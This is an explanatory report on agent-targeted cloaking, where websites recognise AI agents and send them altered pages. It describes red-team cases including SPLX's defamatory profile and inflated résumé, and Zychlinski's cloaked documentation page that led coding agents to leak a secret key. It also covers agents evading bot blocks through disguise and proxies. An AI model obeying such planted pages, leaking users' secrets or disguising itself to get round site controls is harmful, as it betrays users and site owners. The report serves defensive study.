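# Serving AI agents different content than human visitors see

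## What it means to show an AI agent a different page

An AI agent on the web is software built on a language model that opens pages and reads or acts on them for a user. For example, someone asks a chat assistant which hotels near a station take dogs, and the assistant fetches a few pages, reads them and writes an answer. This assumes that the agent received the page its user would have received at the same address, which *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) calls a hidden presumption. The web does not guarantee this. A site that recognises an agent can send it an advertisement, a false fact, a hidden instruction or a plain-text copy of an article, while people using ordinary browsers get the usual page.

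### From question to page

When a person opens a hotel's page, the browser connects to the hotel's server, the computer that answers requests for the page. The connection reveals the visitor's network address, which the server uses to send its reply. The browser then sends a request that names the page and includes headers, which are lines of text about the visitor. The headers give the preferred language, the formats the software can handle, any cookies from earlier visits, and the User-Agent string, which identifies the software. The sender can put any text in that string. Browsers include a name such as Chrome or Firefox, and the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for users includes "ChatGPT-User".

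An agent's request takes the same route as a browser's, has the same parts, and may look the same at first glance. The programmer Simon Willison inspected a request that ChatGPT's agent sent in August 2025 and found an ordinary Chrome User-Agent string. Only a separate header, accompanied by a cryptographic signature, identified the sender as ChatGPT.

The server replies with a status code (200 for success, 403 for a refusal) and usually the content of a page. On most large sites, a program assembles that content when the request arrives, so the same address can return different pages. For example, a visitor from Lyon might get the page in French, a returning customer might see her name, a phone might get a narrower layout, and half the visitors might get a new headline as a test. These variations are common, and they depend on conditions written by the site's operator. The operator can also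 leave some of the conditions to a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that answers requests on the site's behalf.

A site can also choose which page to send based on whether the visitor is an AI agent. *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test site built by the security company SPLX, where a single rule on the User-Agent string was enough to send AI tools a different page. Sites can also use the visitor's network address, the technical characteristics of its software, or its behaviour over time.

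Once a page arrives, a browser displays it to a person. An agent's software typically reduces the page to text and passes that text to a language model, and the person sees what the model writes.

### Who is asking

Four kinds of automated visitor matter here, and AI companies give most of them separate names so that sites can treat them separately.

A training crawler collects pages in bulk for building models. OpenAI's is GPTBot, which gathers content that may be used in training, according to the company's documentation. A search crawler collects pages for an index that a search feature will use later. OpenAI's is OAI-SearchBot, and a site that blocks it will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a bare link. Nobody is waiting for the page when either crawler fetches it, and weeks or months may pass before its content affects an answer, if it ever does.

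A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page in response to a user's request. OpenAI's is called ChatGPT-User, and the company says it does not use it for automatic crawling. Anthropic similarly has ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for fetching pages on request.

An agent driving a browser not only reads pages but also clicks, fills in forms and moves from page to page until it has finished a task. Google uses the name Google-Agent for agents on its own infrastructure that navigate the web and perform actions when a user asks. It added the name to its documentation on 20 March 2026. ChatGPT's cloud browser does similar work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists jobs such as checking whether a restaurant has a table, finding flights that suit the user's dates, and asking businesses for quotes through their public forms.

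The line between fetchers and browser-driving agents is blurry. The CDN Akamai puts both in a single category beside training crawlers and search crawlers (Lyons, 2026, *Introducing More Granular Controls for AI Bot Traffic*), and Google lists Google-Agent among its user-triggered fetchers. The distinction is still useful because a fetcher that reads a false sentence can only repeat it, while an agent in a browser can act on it, for example by booking a room. Agents in browsers are also harder for a site to identify because, as *FP-Agent* (2026) points out, they use real browsers to do things that people normally do.

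Fetchers and browser-driving agents count as AI agents in the sense of the opening paragraph because each has a user who is relying on that particular visit. Crawlers such as GPTBot don't count, because no identifiable person is relying on the request. A site can also serve a crawler a doctored page, but the harm is then spread thinly across the users of a future model.

### Three terms

*Differential serving* is the neutral term for sending different content from the same address depending on who or what requests it. It covers a page in French, a phone layout and a plain-text copy for agents.

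*Cloaking* means showing one class of visitor content that is hidden from another, to deceive or to manipulate a ranking or an answer. The term comes from work against search spam. Google's current policy defines cloaking as presenting different content to users and search engines with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. One of its examples is showing search engines a page about travel destinations while showing people a page about discount drugs.

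*Agent-targeted cloaking* is cloaking in which the agent receives the altered page and its user would have received the ordinary one.

These definitions depend heavily on purpose, which nobody can observe from outside. Chen and colleagues, who set out to measure the practice, therefore leave it out. They use "agent-targeted cloaking" for any difference in content that exceeds the page's normal variation and is triggered by the agent's declared name, without assuming malice. Their classification covers pages with text removed, replaced or added, and text addressed to the language model itself. It also includes pages that a server renders in advance for software that does not run scripts, which they acknowledge is a sanctioned practice. This broad definition is sensible for a measurement, but it means that some sites they count may only have simplified their layout for machines, so their figure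 for cloaking should not be read as a figure for deception.

### What it is not

Cloaking is most often confused with blocking, which is far more common. A site can ask automated visitors to stay away by listing them in robots.txt, a public file of rules for bots. Compliance is voluntary. Anthropic states that its bots follow these rules, OpenAI warns that they may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person started the visit, and Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them. A site can also refuse to send the page. This can still spoil an answer if the model treats the error notice as the article. But a refusal is recognisable, so well-designed software can report it to the user. When a site blocks ChatGPT's cloud browser, for instance, the task may stop, and ChatGPT can hand the page or source back to the user to look at. Cloaking is harder to detect because an altered page arrives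 with the same success code as an unaltered one.

Personalisation is harder to distinguish from targeting agents, because it also gives the agent and its user different pages. Suppose an agent runs in a data centre in Virginia and its user lives in Munich. The agent may well see prices in dollars, while the user's browser would show euros. The site has not targeted the agent, because a person in Virginia would see dollars too. A test for targeting keeps everything else fixed and changes only whether the visitor appears to be an agent. If the content changes with that alone, personalisation cannot explain it. One comparison is not enough to establish this, because headlines, adverts and timestamps can change between any two visits to the same page.

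A site can also hide text inside a page that it sends to everybody. White letters on a white background, or letters of size zero, are invisible to a human reader but not to software that reads the underlying code. Google calls this hidden text abuse and has a separate rule for it. Because every visitor receives the hidden text, a suspicious one can find it by opening the page's source code in an ordinary browser. This doesn't work with a cloaked page, because the site sends that browser a version without the text meant for the AI agent.

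People often confuse hidden text with *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing text in a page so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction. Injection is defined by what the text does to the model, whereas cloaking is defined by who receives the text. An attacker can put an instruction in a page that everyone downloads, or can combine the two techniques by sending the instruction only to agents, as Zychlinski (2025) proposes in *A Whole New World*. Cloaking can also be done without an instruction, for example by showing agents a false price.

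### The missing witness

Search-engine cloaking deceives a crawler in order to attract human visitors. The drawback for the cloaker is that those visitors see the real page. Someone who clicked on a result for beach holidays and landed on a page selling discount drugs knows at once that something is wrong, and can leave, complain, or report the site. Victims also see the harmful page in a cloaking trick that Zychlinski describes from the security world, in which a malicious site sends a harmless page to the network addresses of security companies and the harmful one to home users.

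With an agent, the positions are reversed. The software is the only reader of the altered page, and the person gets an answer. Chen and colleagues describe agent-targeted cloaking as having no witness, unlike search cloaking, where the user who clicked through was one. The cloaker no longer needs the person to visit. This seems to matter more than the trick's technical novelty, which is slight.

Users vary in how often they click through. Lyons notes that people may get what they need from an AI response without going to the site. This is a vendor's observation, not a measurement, but it is plausible, since avoiding that visit seems to be the main reason to use an answer engine. Products also increasingly browse out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* advertises a browser in which Claude opens sites and reads pages while the user does other work.

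Some agents let the user watch them browse. OpenAI describes a browser inside its desktop app in which the user can follow and inspect the page, and its cloud browser may supply screenshots. However, the user sees the same page the agent received, including any alterations made for agents. Detecting those alterations requires comparing that page with the one human visitors receive.

### A hotel with two cancellation policies

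In an invented example, the Hotel Miramar's website lists a double room at €140 a night. In a browser, the line under the price reads "no refunds". The hotel's web developer has added a rule that changes this line to "free cancellation" if the User-Agent string contains the name of a known AI agent. The rest of the page is identical.

Ana may have to call off her trip, so she asks her assistant for a room she can cancel. The assistant's fetcher requests the Miramar's page and identifies itself by name, as its operator has documented. The server matches the name and sends the altered version with a success code. The model accurately reports that this version offers a room at €140 with free cancellation, and it recommends the Miramar with a link to the page.

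There is some evidence that changes in a page carry through to answers in this way. Chen and colleagues gave six language models the browser's and the agent's copies of real pages, and had another model judge whether the answers would leave a user with materially different information. Where a site had replaced text, the judge found such a difference 31 to 60 percentage points more often than it did between two ordinary browser visits. Most of these changes were not lies. A one-line change could easily drop out of a general summary, but Ana asked about the line that the hotel changed.

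She can't tell from the answer that the assistant was shown a different page. The answer is fluent and specific, and it cites the hotel itself, which is normally the best source for its own terms. If she asks the assistant to check again, it will use the same fetcher and trigger the same rule. A rival assistant may give her what looks like independent confirmation if the developer's list of names includes that assistant too.

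Her best chance of noticing the discrepancy is to follow the link, where she will find "no refunds". OpenAI advises users of the cloud browser to review the result and its source before relying on it. But language models are known to misread pages, and the page she sees looks normal, so she will probably blame the assistant and book elsewhere. The hotel will go on serving the altered page to other agents.

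If Ana doesn't follow the link and lets an agent make the booking, a careful product will ask her to confirm first, but the confirmation will show the terms as the agent read them. She may still see the real terms at the payment stage or in the hotel's email, if the hotel includes them there and she reads that far. Otherwise she learns about them when she cancels and asks for her €140 back. The hotel then refers her to its website, where the line under the price reads "no refunds".

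## How a website recognises an AI agent

The Hotel Miramar's developer could easily recognise Ana's assistant because it gave its name in the User-Agent string. Many agents give no name, or send the same string as an ordinary browser, so a site has to identify them from other evidence. This evidence reaches the server in a fixed order, starting with the visitor's network address, followed by the opening of the encrypted connection and then the headers. The server then has to send a response before it can learn whether the visitor runs scripts, what sort of browser runs them, and how the visitor types and scrolls.

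The order in which evidence arrives matters for cloaking because a fetcher may request only one page. To deceive it, a site must either decide using the evidence it has before sending the first page, or send a harmless page as a test and serve the altered one on the next request.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of evidence reveals about a visitor. In January and February 2026, they sent six agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern) to their own test websites. They added visits by people and by older automation tools. They then trained a classifier on four fifths of the visits and used it to identify the visitor in each of the rest.

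| Evidence given to the classifier | Visitors named correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Opening of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Headers and browser characteristics | 93.1% |
| Everything | 99.3% |

The last figure is impressive, but the test included only 40 human visits, all from two of the researchers' own computers. The result is good evidence that a site can tell known agents apart, but much weaker evidence that it can tell an agent from the general public.

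### Evidence from the first request

A visitor's network address shows whose network it is using and roughly where the visitor is. An address in a data centre suggests that the visitor is software, since most people browse from homes, offices and phones. Some AI companies publish the addresses their bots use, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User really comes from OpenAI.

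An agent can change its address cheaply by renting a proxy, which passes its traffic through someone else's connection. ChatGPT Agent always reached the test sites through Cloudflare's network, but the cloud versions of BrowserUse and Skyvern each arrived from more than thirty networks. Almost none of their addresses appeared to belong to a data centre, because both services advertise proxies on home connections. Addresses can also mislead a site about people, since someone using a VPN may appear to be in a data centre. A simple download tool on a respectable network may pass. When Fayolle and colleagues ran such tools from university addresses, Cloudflare's free bot protection let them through, even though the tools' User-Agent strings plainly named them.

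Next, the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The list varies between programs, and the resulting pattern is called a TLS fingerprint, after TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A website can detect a simple script that identifies itself as Chrome if its list differs from Chrome's. ChatGPT Agent offered 28 encryption methods and only 12 options, and the classifier recognised it every time from its TLS fingerprint alone. But agents running on the researchers' own machines mostly had the same fingerprints as the researchers' browsers.

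*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues, without testing this, that this signal is the hardest to fake because the faker has to modify the browser's encryption code. But an agent that runs a real copy of Chrome already has Chrome's fingerprint and doesn't need to fake it.

A TLS fingerprint can also identify the machine an agent runs on instead of the agent itself. Kang and colleagues ran six agents through a test site 30 times each, and the clearest difference in how they connected was the order in which they listed three encryption methods. Chrome chooses that order based on whether the processor has special hardware for one of the methods. The difference therefore probably came from the machines, and an agent that moves to another machine may list the methods in a different order.

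A website can also check whether a visitor's headers are consistent. Changing the User-Agent string is easy, but a real browser sends other headers that have to agree with it, and agents often get these wrong. In tests by Kang and colleagues, AutoGen's User-Agent string was usually that of Microsoft Edge, but another header on 93% of its requests was that of a version of Chrome that runs without a window. Browser Use sent combinations that no real browser produces on 89% of its requests. Developers can fix these programming mistakes once they know about them. People also fail this check when they install an extension that changes their User-Agent string, as some do for privacy.

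### Evidence from scripts

Many fetchers download a page's code without running its scripts. A site can test for this by including a small script that reports back when it runs. If no report arrives, that suggests a fetcher, but the visitor may also be a search crawler, a person who has turned scripts off or someone who lost their connection. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their study because they don't run scripts, and called such visitors trivial to detect. An agent passes this test by using a real browser, which takes more computing power for each page.

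If the script does run, it can read details such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Browser-control programs such as Selenium and Playwright normally set a flag that any script can read. ChatGPT Agent's remote browser reported a 1280 by 960 screen and 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a home computer. *FP-Agent*, a separate study, recorded the same values. *A Whole New World* notes that when an agent works through a browser extension, a script can look for the extension's identifier or for files it loads into the page.

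An agent's developer can overwrite all these values, but has to keep them consistent with one another. Several "stealth modes" fail to do this. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in any browser. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, accepted Crawl4AI and the cloud version of BrowserUse in their normal modes but rejected both in stealth mode. BrowserUse was rejected partly because its stealth traffic came from addresses in data centres with poor reputations.

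Browser characteristics are much less useful when the agent runs on an ordinary computer. *FP-Agent* found that OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use had identical characteristics on the same Mac. A human visitor's browser on that Mac could well have them too.

Few sites write these checks themselves, because bot-management companies and makers of cloaking software sell them. *Canvassing the Fingerprinters* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues, 2025) found one common technique on 12.7% of the 20,000 most popular sites. It makes the browser draw a hidden image, whose exact pixels depend on the computer's hardware and software. *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) found that Akamai's script sends 132 browser attributes to the company's servers, and Human Security's sends 65.

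They also bought a subscription to one service, Fingerprint Pro, and tested how it responded to changes in one attribute at a time. The study examined its main product, which recognises returning visitors. The service also gives each visitor an anomaly score from 0 to 1 and treats anything above 0.5 as tampering. Changing the User-Agent string to a different browser or operating system raised the score to about 0.99, and so did the extensions that ordinary people use for this. The service detected standard automation software but not a modified version. Two cookies were enough for it to recognise a visitor after everything else had changed. A site could use the same method to remember that a visitor is an agent, for as long as the agent keeps its cookies.

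### Evidence from behaviour

Agents and people differ most clearly in how they use a page. *FP-Agent* compared seven agents with 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The students' pointers moved across the screen in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser pasted text into forms. Manus typed, but with little more than a millisecond between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac and then pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

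A classifier using only such behaviour separated the agents from the students and from one another almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell from 0.999 to 0.63 when it was tested on flight booking, a task it had not seen in training. Adding browser characteristics raised the score to 0.97, but these partly identify the computers used in the study, as they do in the work of Fayolle and colleagues.

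Behaviour also takes time to observe. The combined classifier needed about one minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the behavioural classifier needed about three minutes. Kang and colleagues, who also used connection and header data, reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. None of these methods helps identify a fetcher that reads one page and never clicks.

A person's behaviour can also look like an agent's. A password manager fills in a form instantly, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer. Developers can make an agent look more human by adding pauses and curved pointer movements. This slows the agent down, and Kang and colleagues doubt that it would be convincing in detail, but no study covered here tested an agent built to imitate a person closely.

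### Fetchers, remote browsers and the user's own browser

A fetcher that declares itself is the easiest agent to recognise. Matching its name takes no statistics and works before the server sends anything.

An agent in a remote browser is harder to recognise, but it tends to run on the same kind of machine every time. ChatGPT Agent's unusual screen size and core count come from OpenAI's computers, so they stay the same for every user. A site that checks the agent's cryptographic signature doesn't have to guess. If a remote agent doesn't identify itself and uses residential proxies, the site has to rely on browser characteristics and behaviour.

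An agent inside the user's own browser is the hardest to tell from the user, because nearly everything the server receives comes from the user's computer. The address and the copy of Chrome are the user's, and an extension such as Claude for Chrome can use the cookies of accounts where the user is already logged in. Perplexity's Comet browser works similarly. Its assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to go next, according to a US appeals court ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* reports that Amazon, which sued Perplexity over this, complained that Comet sends the same User-Agent string as Chrome. The appeals court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help, according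 to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

*FP-Agent* reports that with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots switched on, only Manus, which runs remotely and is on Cloudflare's list of known bots, failed to complete its tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude for Chrome and Comet continued from the researchers' own machines. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, both running locally, got past every defence, although on other attempts Claude refused to solve one of the puzzles.

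A person and an agent can also take turns in the same browser window, so a website may identify its visitor correctly and be wrong a minute later. For example, Ana might log in and choose her dates, then let an agent compare the rooms.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of disguising its fetchers as ordinary browsers (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, 2025). For its test, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in their robots.txt files, and blocked Perplexity's declared fetchers by name. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content.

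According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared fetcher, requests arrived with the User-Agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched between networks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared fetcher, and said it had identified the disguised traffic using machine learning and network signals. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped when told to. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

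Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had identified the wrong company, and that most of the disguised traffic came from other customers of BrowserBase, a firm that rents out remote browsers to AI agents. It claimed to make fewer than 45,000 BrowserBase requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Perplexity also objected to the word "crawler", since its assistant reads a page only when a user's question calls for it. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes Perplexity as arguing that if Cloudflare could not tell "a helpful digital assistant from a malicious scraper", it should not be deciding which traffic was legitimate.

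Perplexity may be right that Cloudflare wrongly attributed millions of requests to it. A remote-browser firm's customers can all have much the same fingerprint, so the fingerprint may identify the firm but not the customer. Cloudflare's post gives daily totals but not the logs that would show whose requests they were. Perplexity's reply does much less to explain what happened on Cloudflare's test sites. Nobody else had reason to visit them, and their content appeared in Perplexity's answers after Cloudflare had blocked the declared fetchers. Even if BrowserBase fetched those pages, it would have done so for Perplexity. Perplexity most likely did get around blocks by using undeclared browsers, but the scale is unknown.

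### From signals to a score

No single signal is reliable, so sites add them up. Commercial services learn the weights from large amounts of traffic and keep them secret. A simple version, with invented weights, could work like this:

1. If the User-Agent string names a known agent and the address is in that agent's published range, treat the visitor as that agent and stop.
2. Otherwise start at 0. Add 25 points for a data-centre address, 35 if the TLS fingerprint doesn't fit the browser named in the User-Agent string, and 25 if the headers contradict one another.
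3. If the total is 60 or more, treat the visitor as an agent. If not, send the normal page with a script in it.
4. Add 30 points if the script never runs, 50 if it finds the automation flag, and 25 if the typing or pointer movements don't look human.
5. Compare the new total with 60 before answering the next request.

A fetcher in a data centre that pretends to be Chrome scores 60 points, 25 for its address and 35 for its TLS fingerprint. A person at home whose extension presents Chrome as Firefox also scores 60, because the rule counts this harmless habit twice, adding 35 points for the TLS fingerprint and 25 for the headers. Claude for Chrome, running on its user's laptop, starts at 0 and reaches 25 after filling in a form, so the rule classifies it as a person.

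Even a good detector can flag more people than agents when agents are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 visitors are agents, and the detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of people. It flags 950 agents and 990 people.

For an honest site, the harm from those mistakes depends on how it treats visitors it identifies as agents. If it blocks them, it turns away 990 possible customers. If it only sends them a plainer copy of the page, those 990 people still get the right facts. Missing an agent usually does an honest site little harm, because the agent reads the same page as everyone else, but a site that wants to keep its text away from AI companies loses that protection.

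A deceptive site risks more by mistaking a person for an agent than by missing an agent. If the Miramar mistakes a guest for an agent, the guest sees "free cancellation" and can keep a screenshot as evidence if the hotel refuses a refund. If it misses an agent, the agent reads "no refunds" and perhaps recommends another hotel, but nobody learns that there was a second version. The hotel therefore has reason to alter the page only for visitors it is sure are agents, especially fetchers that identify themselves in their user-agent string. A rule that reacts only to "ChatGPT-User" will almost never show a guest the wrong version, unless she sets her browser's user agent to that name to see what the hotel sends back.

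## False facts and hidden instructions shown only to agents

A rule like the Miramar's only decides which page the agent gets. The agent's software then treats the altered page like any other, and the model reads its text in one stream with the user's question and any other fetched pages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a key reason injected text works is that models can't separate instructions from data in that stream.

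A site that exploits this may want to change what the agent reports, what it ranks or recommends, or what it does. Changing a report only requires the model to accept a statement as true. Changing a ranking also requires that statement to outweigh what competitors' pages offer. Changing an action requires an agent with tools, such as a logged-in browser or the ability to run commands, and a model that will follow a web page's instructions to use them. One line can have more than one of these effects. Ana's assistant falsely reported that the Miramar offered free cancellation, and recommended the hotel for that reason.

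### Changing what the agent reports

In October 2025, SPLX built a portfolio site for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane of Portland, Oregon. People with ordinary browsers saw an upbeat professional biography. When the User-Agent string named an AI tool, such as ChatGPT-User or PerplexityBot, the server sent a profile that called her a product saboteur and listed made-up project failures and ethical violations. According to SPLX, OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the hostile profile and described her as unreliable and unfit to hire. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged a problem.

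SPLX didn't publish the questions it asked or say how often it asked them. Inventing the person also made the attack easier, since the tools had no other source to compare with the page. The scenario is also a little odd because a designer's own website has no reason to defame her. Someone who wanted to harm a real designer would need a separate page, and the agent would have to find that page and believe it over hers. A business that lies in its own favour avoids both problems because it can use its own website.

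Some assistants repeat a claim from a single page more readily than others. For Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, testers wrote a fake review page in June 2026 for earbuds that don't exist. The page claimed, without a source, that the battery failed after about three months. This text was visible to any visitor, so the test involved no cloaking. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE repeated the claim as fact, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek repeated it with a warning that the evidence was thin. Each of the eight was tested only once, so the even split may be partly luck. The cautious assistants might well have accepted a hotel's statement of its own terms, which invites less suspicion than an anonymous complaint.

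A false fact can persist after the visit if the agent saves what it reads. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey of attacks on AI agents by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes how text planted in an agent's memory or document store can influence later sessions. The studies it cites did not use cloaked pages, but a cloaked page would be one way to plant the text.

### Changing what the agent ranks or recommends

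For its second test, SPLX wrote a job posting, a set of evaluation criteria and five fictional résumés, each on its own page. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI tools a version of her résumé with grander titles, extra claims of leadership, and achievements worded to appeal to an automated evaluator. This version contained no instructions to the model. Atlas gave Carter 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first, ahead of Jessica Morales with 78. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that human visitors saw, Carter scored 26 and came last.

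This comparison changed two things at once, because Atlas read the first set of résumés from the web and SPLX supplied the second set as downloaded files. Switching to files probably made little difference, since the other four candidates scored the same both times (78, 38, 34 and 27). SPLX doesn't say whether it repeated the test.

Atlas reasonably gave a stronger résumé a higher score. Applicants can exaggerate without cloaking, but an openly exaggerated résumé is risky because former colleagues may read it and object. Cloaking removes that risk by showing them the modest version. A recruiter who opens Carter's page can still notice the mismatch, as Ana could, so the trick works best when software selects the candidates and no person checks their pages.

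A site may not need false facts to improve its ranking. Franklin and colleagues describe pages filled with confident, authoritative phrasing, which can bias a model's summary without giving the model any command. Writing like this might put off some of a hotel's guests, but the hotel could show it only to agents and keep the normal text for people.

### Changing what the agent does

In *A Whole New World*, published in August 2025, Zychlinski tested whether a cloaked page could make an agent hand over a secret. He built an internal website with a page of API documentation, which tells programmers how to connect their software to a service. Human visitors received the documentation. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a request to authenticate with the value of an environment variable, along with instructions for looking it up. Environment variables are settings on a computer that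 programs can read, and programmers often keep access keys in them. The site was designed to provide the real documentation once it had the secret, so that the programmer would get a useful answer and have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

Zychlinski tested the attack in Cursor, a coding tool whose agent works on the user's machine, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He reports that it succeeded in all cases.

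The request probably worked because it looked like a normal step in the task, since programmers do have to log in to read some documentation. Security researchers call this kind of attack a confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its own authority. Franklin and colleagues explain that the attacker needs to control something the agent reads, and the agent needs access to private data and a way to send it out. All three conditions were met in the case of Cursor's agent. Franklin and colleagues also cite a study in which injected commands presented as helpful guidance for the task made five different agents leak files and passwords, with success rates above 80%.

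The paper does not give the number of trials. If each model was tested only once, the true success rate could be well below 100%, because an attack that works 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). It also doesn't say whether Cursor asked the user for permission before reading the variable. The paper describes more alarming scenarios, such as an agent sending an attacker the user's cookies and browsing history, but its experiment didn't test them.

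### What cloaking adds to prompt injection

Zychlinski did not compare his cloaked page with one that showed the same request to everyone. Such a page would probably have produced the same result, because the model would have received the same text. The theft of the key is therefore evidence that prompt injection works. Cloaking was supposed to conceal the request, but the experiment didn't measure whether it did, since Zychlinski reports no attempt to find the altered page with a security scanner.

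There are still strong reasons to think these attacks can stay hidden. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents*, a post from Zychlinski's employer, concludes that scanning the content sent to the user cannot detect the attack, because the user gets a clean page. Zychlinski's design also sends the harmless page to known security crawlers and any visitor the server can't identify. But a scanner can pose as an agent, and a site that checks only the User-Agent string will then send it the altered page.

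Cloaking also frees the attacker from having to hide text within the page, where it may not reach the model. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put instructions in six places on a test page. The software that turned the page into text dropped two of them, one in a code comment and one in an image description, so the model never received them. An attacker with a page that only agents see can put the request in the main text, in normal type. Text extraction will keep it, and a filter that looks for invisible text will not flag it.

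The agent can't discover the deception by reading its own copy more carefully. Suppose one hotel sends "free cancellation" to everyone and another sends it only to agents. If the two pages are otherwise the same, the model receives identical input in both cases, so even a more intelligent model couldn't work out from it which hotel is lying. An honest server can include a header indicating that the page depends on the User-Agent string, but a deceptive server can leave it out. The model may notice that a page is strange or contradicts another source, but free cancellation is an ordinary offer. To learn that another version exists, the agent needs a second copy, requested in a way that makes the site take the requester for a different visitor.

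### Tests on newer models

*AI Agent Traps* lists "dynamic cloaking" as a type of attack and says there is evidence that malicious websites can detect agents and serve them content that people never see. It cites Zychlinski's paper as the evidence, so this is not a replication. The Decoder quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but *AI Agent Traps* describes attacks on groups of agents and on human overseers as more theoretical.

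No one seems to have published a repeat of Zychlinski's experiment with models from 2026. The closest tests put instructions in pages that were the same for every visitor. Search Engine World's earbuds page contained a hidden instruction telling AI assistants to praise the product and add a code to the answer. Nine of the twelve assistants fetched the page, and only Mistral followed the instruction. Claude, Grok and Kimi told the user about it. The testers deliberately made the instruction blatant, so the result is weak evidence of how the assistants would handle a subtle one.

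Saxton tested his own agent system in September 2026 with a fake council page about bin collections. The page's hidden instructions included running a command, emailing his configuration files to an outside address, and telling him that the £52 subscription was free. He asked about the bins through three routes. Each time, the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions that had reached it as untrusted text, and followed none of them. The test covered only one person's system and one page, but one of the routes used an agent that could run commands and send email.

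These results are encouraging for crude injections but much less so for cloaked false facts. Saxton's page gave the price as £52 and contained a separate instruction to say something else, so the model had access to both the fact and the attempt to change it. A cloaked page would just give the price as zero. The earbuds test shows the same weakness on a small scale, because only one of nine assistants followed the instruction, but four of eight repeated the unsupported claim as fact. Learning to ignore commands from web pages does not teach a model to doubt the prices they list. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that current benchmarks test whether an agent can use its tools correctly but never what happens if the tools return false information.

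In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the wider problem of prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that Atlas's agent mode increased exposure to it, according to Fortune (2025). It planned to use automated systems to search for successful attacks, to train its models against them and to respond quickly to new ones. This may well make agents better at refusing requests like the one on Zychlinski's documentation page, but it is harder to see how it would help with SPLX's résumé, which contained no request.

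### Zychlinski's proposed defences

*A Whole New World* proposes several defences but doesn't test them. One is for agents to vary their User-Agent strings, screen sizes and other characteristics so that sites can't recognise them. If this worked, it would protect against false facts as well as hidden instructions, because sites could not target agents with the altered page. But it would require agents to disguise themselves as people, which is what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. Honest site owners who want to know who is visiting would have good reason to block them.

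Another proposal is to remove hidden elements from web content and mark the rest as outside material before the model reads it. Removing hidden elements would not stop a request in the main text. Marking may not help much either, since Chen and colleagues found that sites' published directives influenced models about as much even when the models were told to treat retrieved text as untrusted.

Zychlinski also suggests dividing the agent in two. A "planner" model makes the decisions and never reads a raw web page, while an "executor" with few privileges reads pages and passes back structured data. Saxton's system is similar in that only one part may read pages, and that part has read-only tools. If any part reads a page, a separate program prevents it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of the run. Saxton relies on this block more than on his test result,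 because the next malicious page will use different wording and the model may not refuse. Such a barrier would probably have protected the key in Zychlinski's experiment. It would not have helped Ana, because "cancellation: free" is valid structured data.

The remaining proposals are for security companies, which could run crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitor to make a cloaking site reveal its other page. They could also send out decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to get data it shouldn't have. A decoy might catch a site that asks for access keys, but a false price wouldn't trigger the alarm.

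### Laboratory pages and live sites

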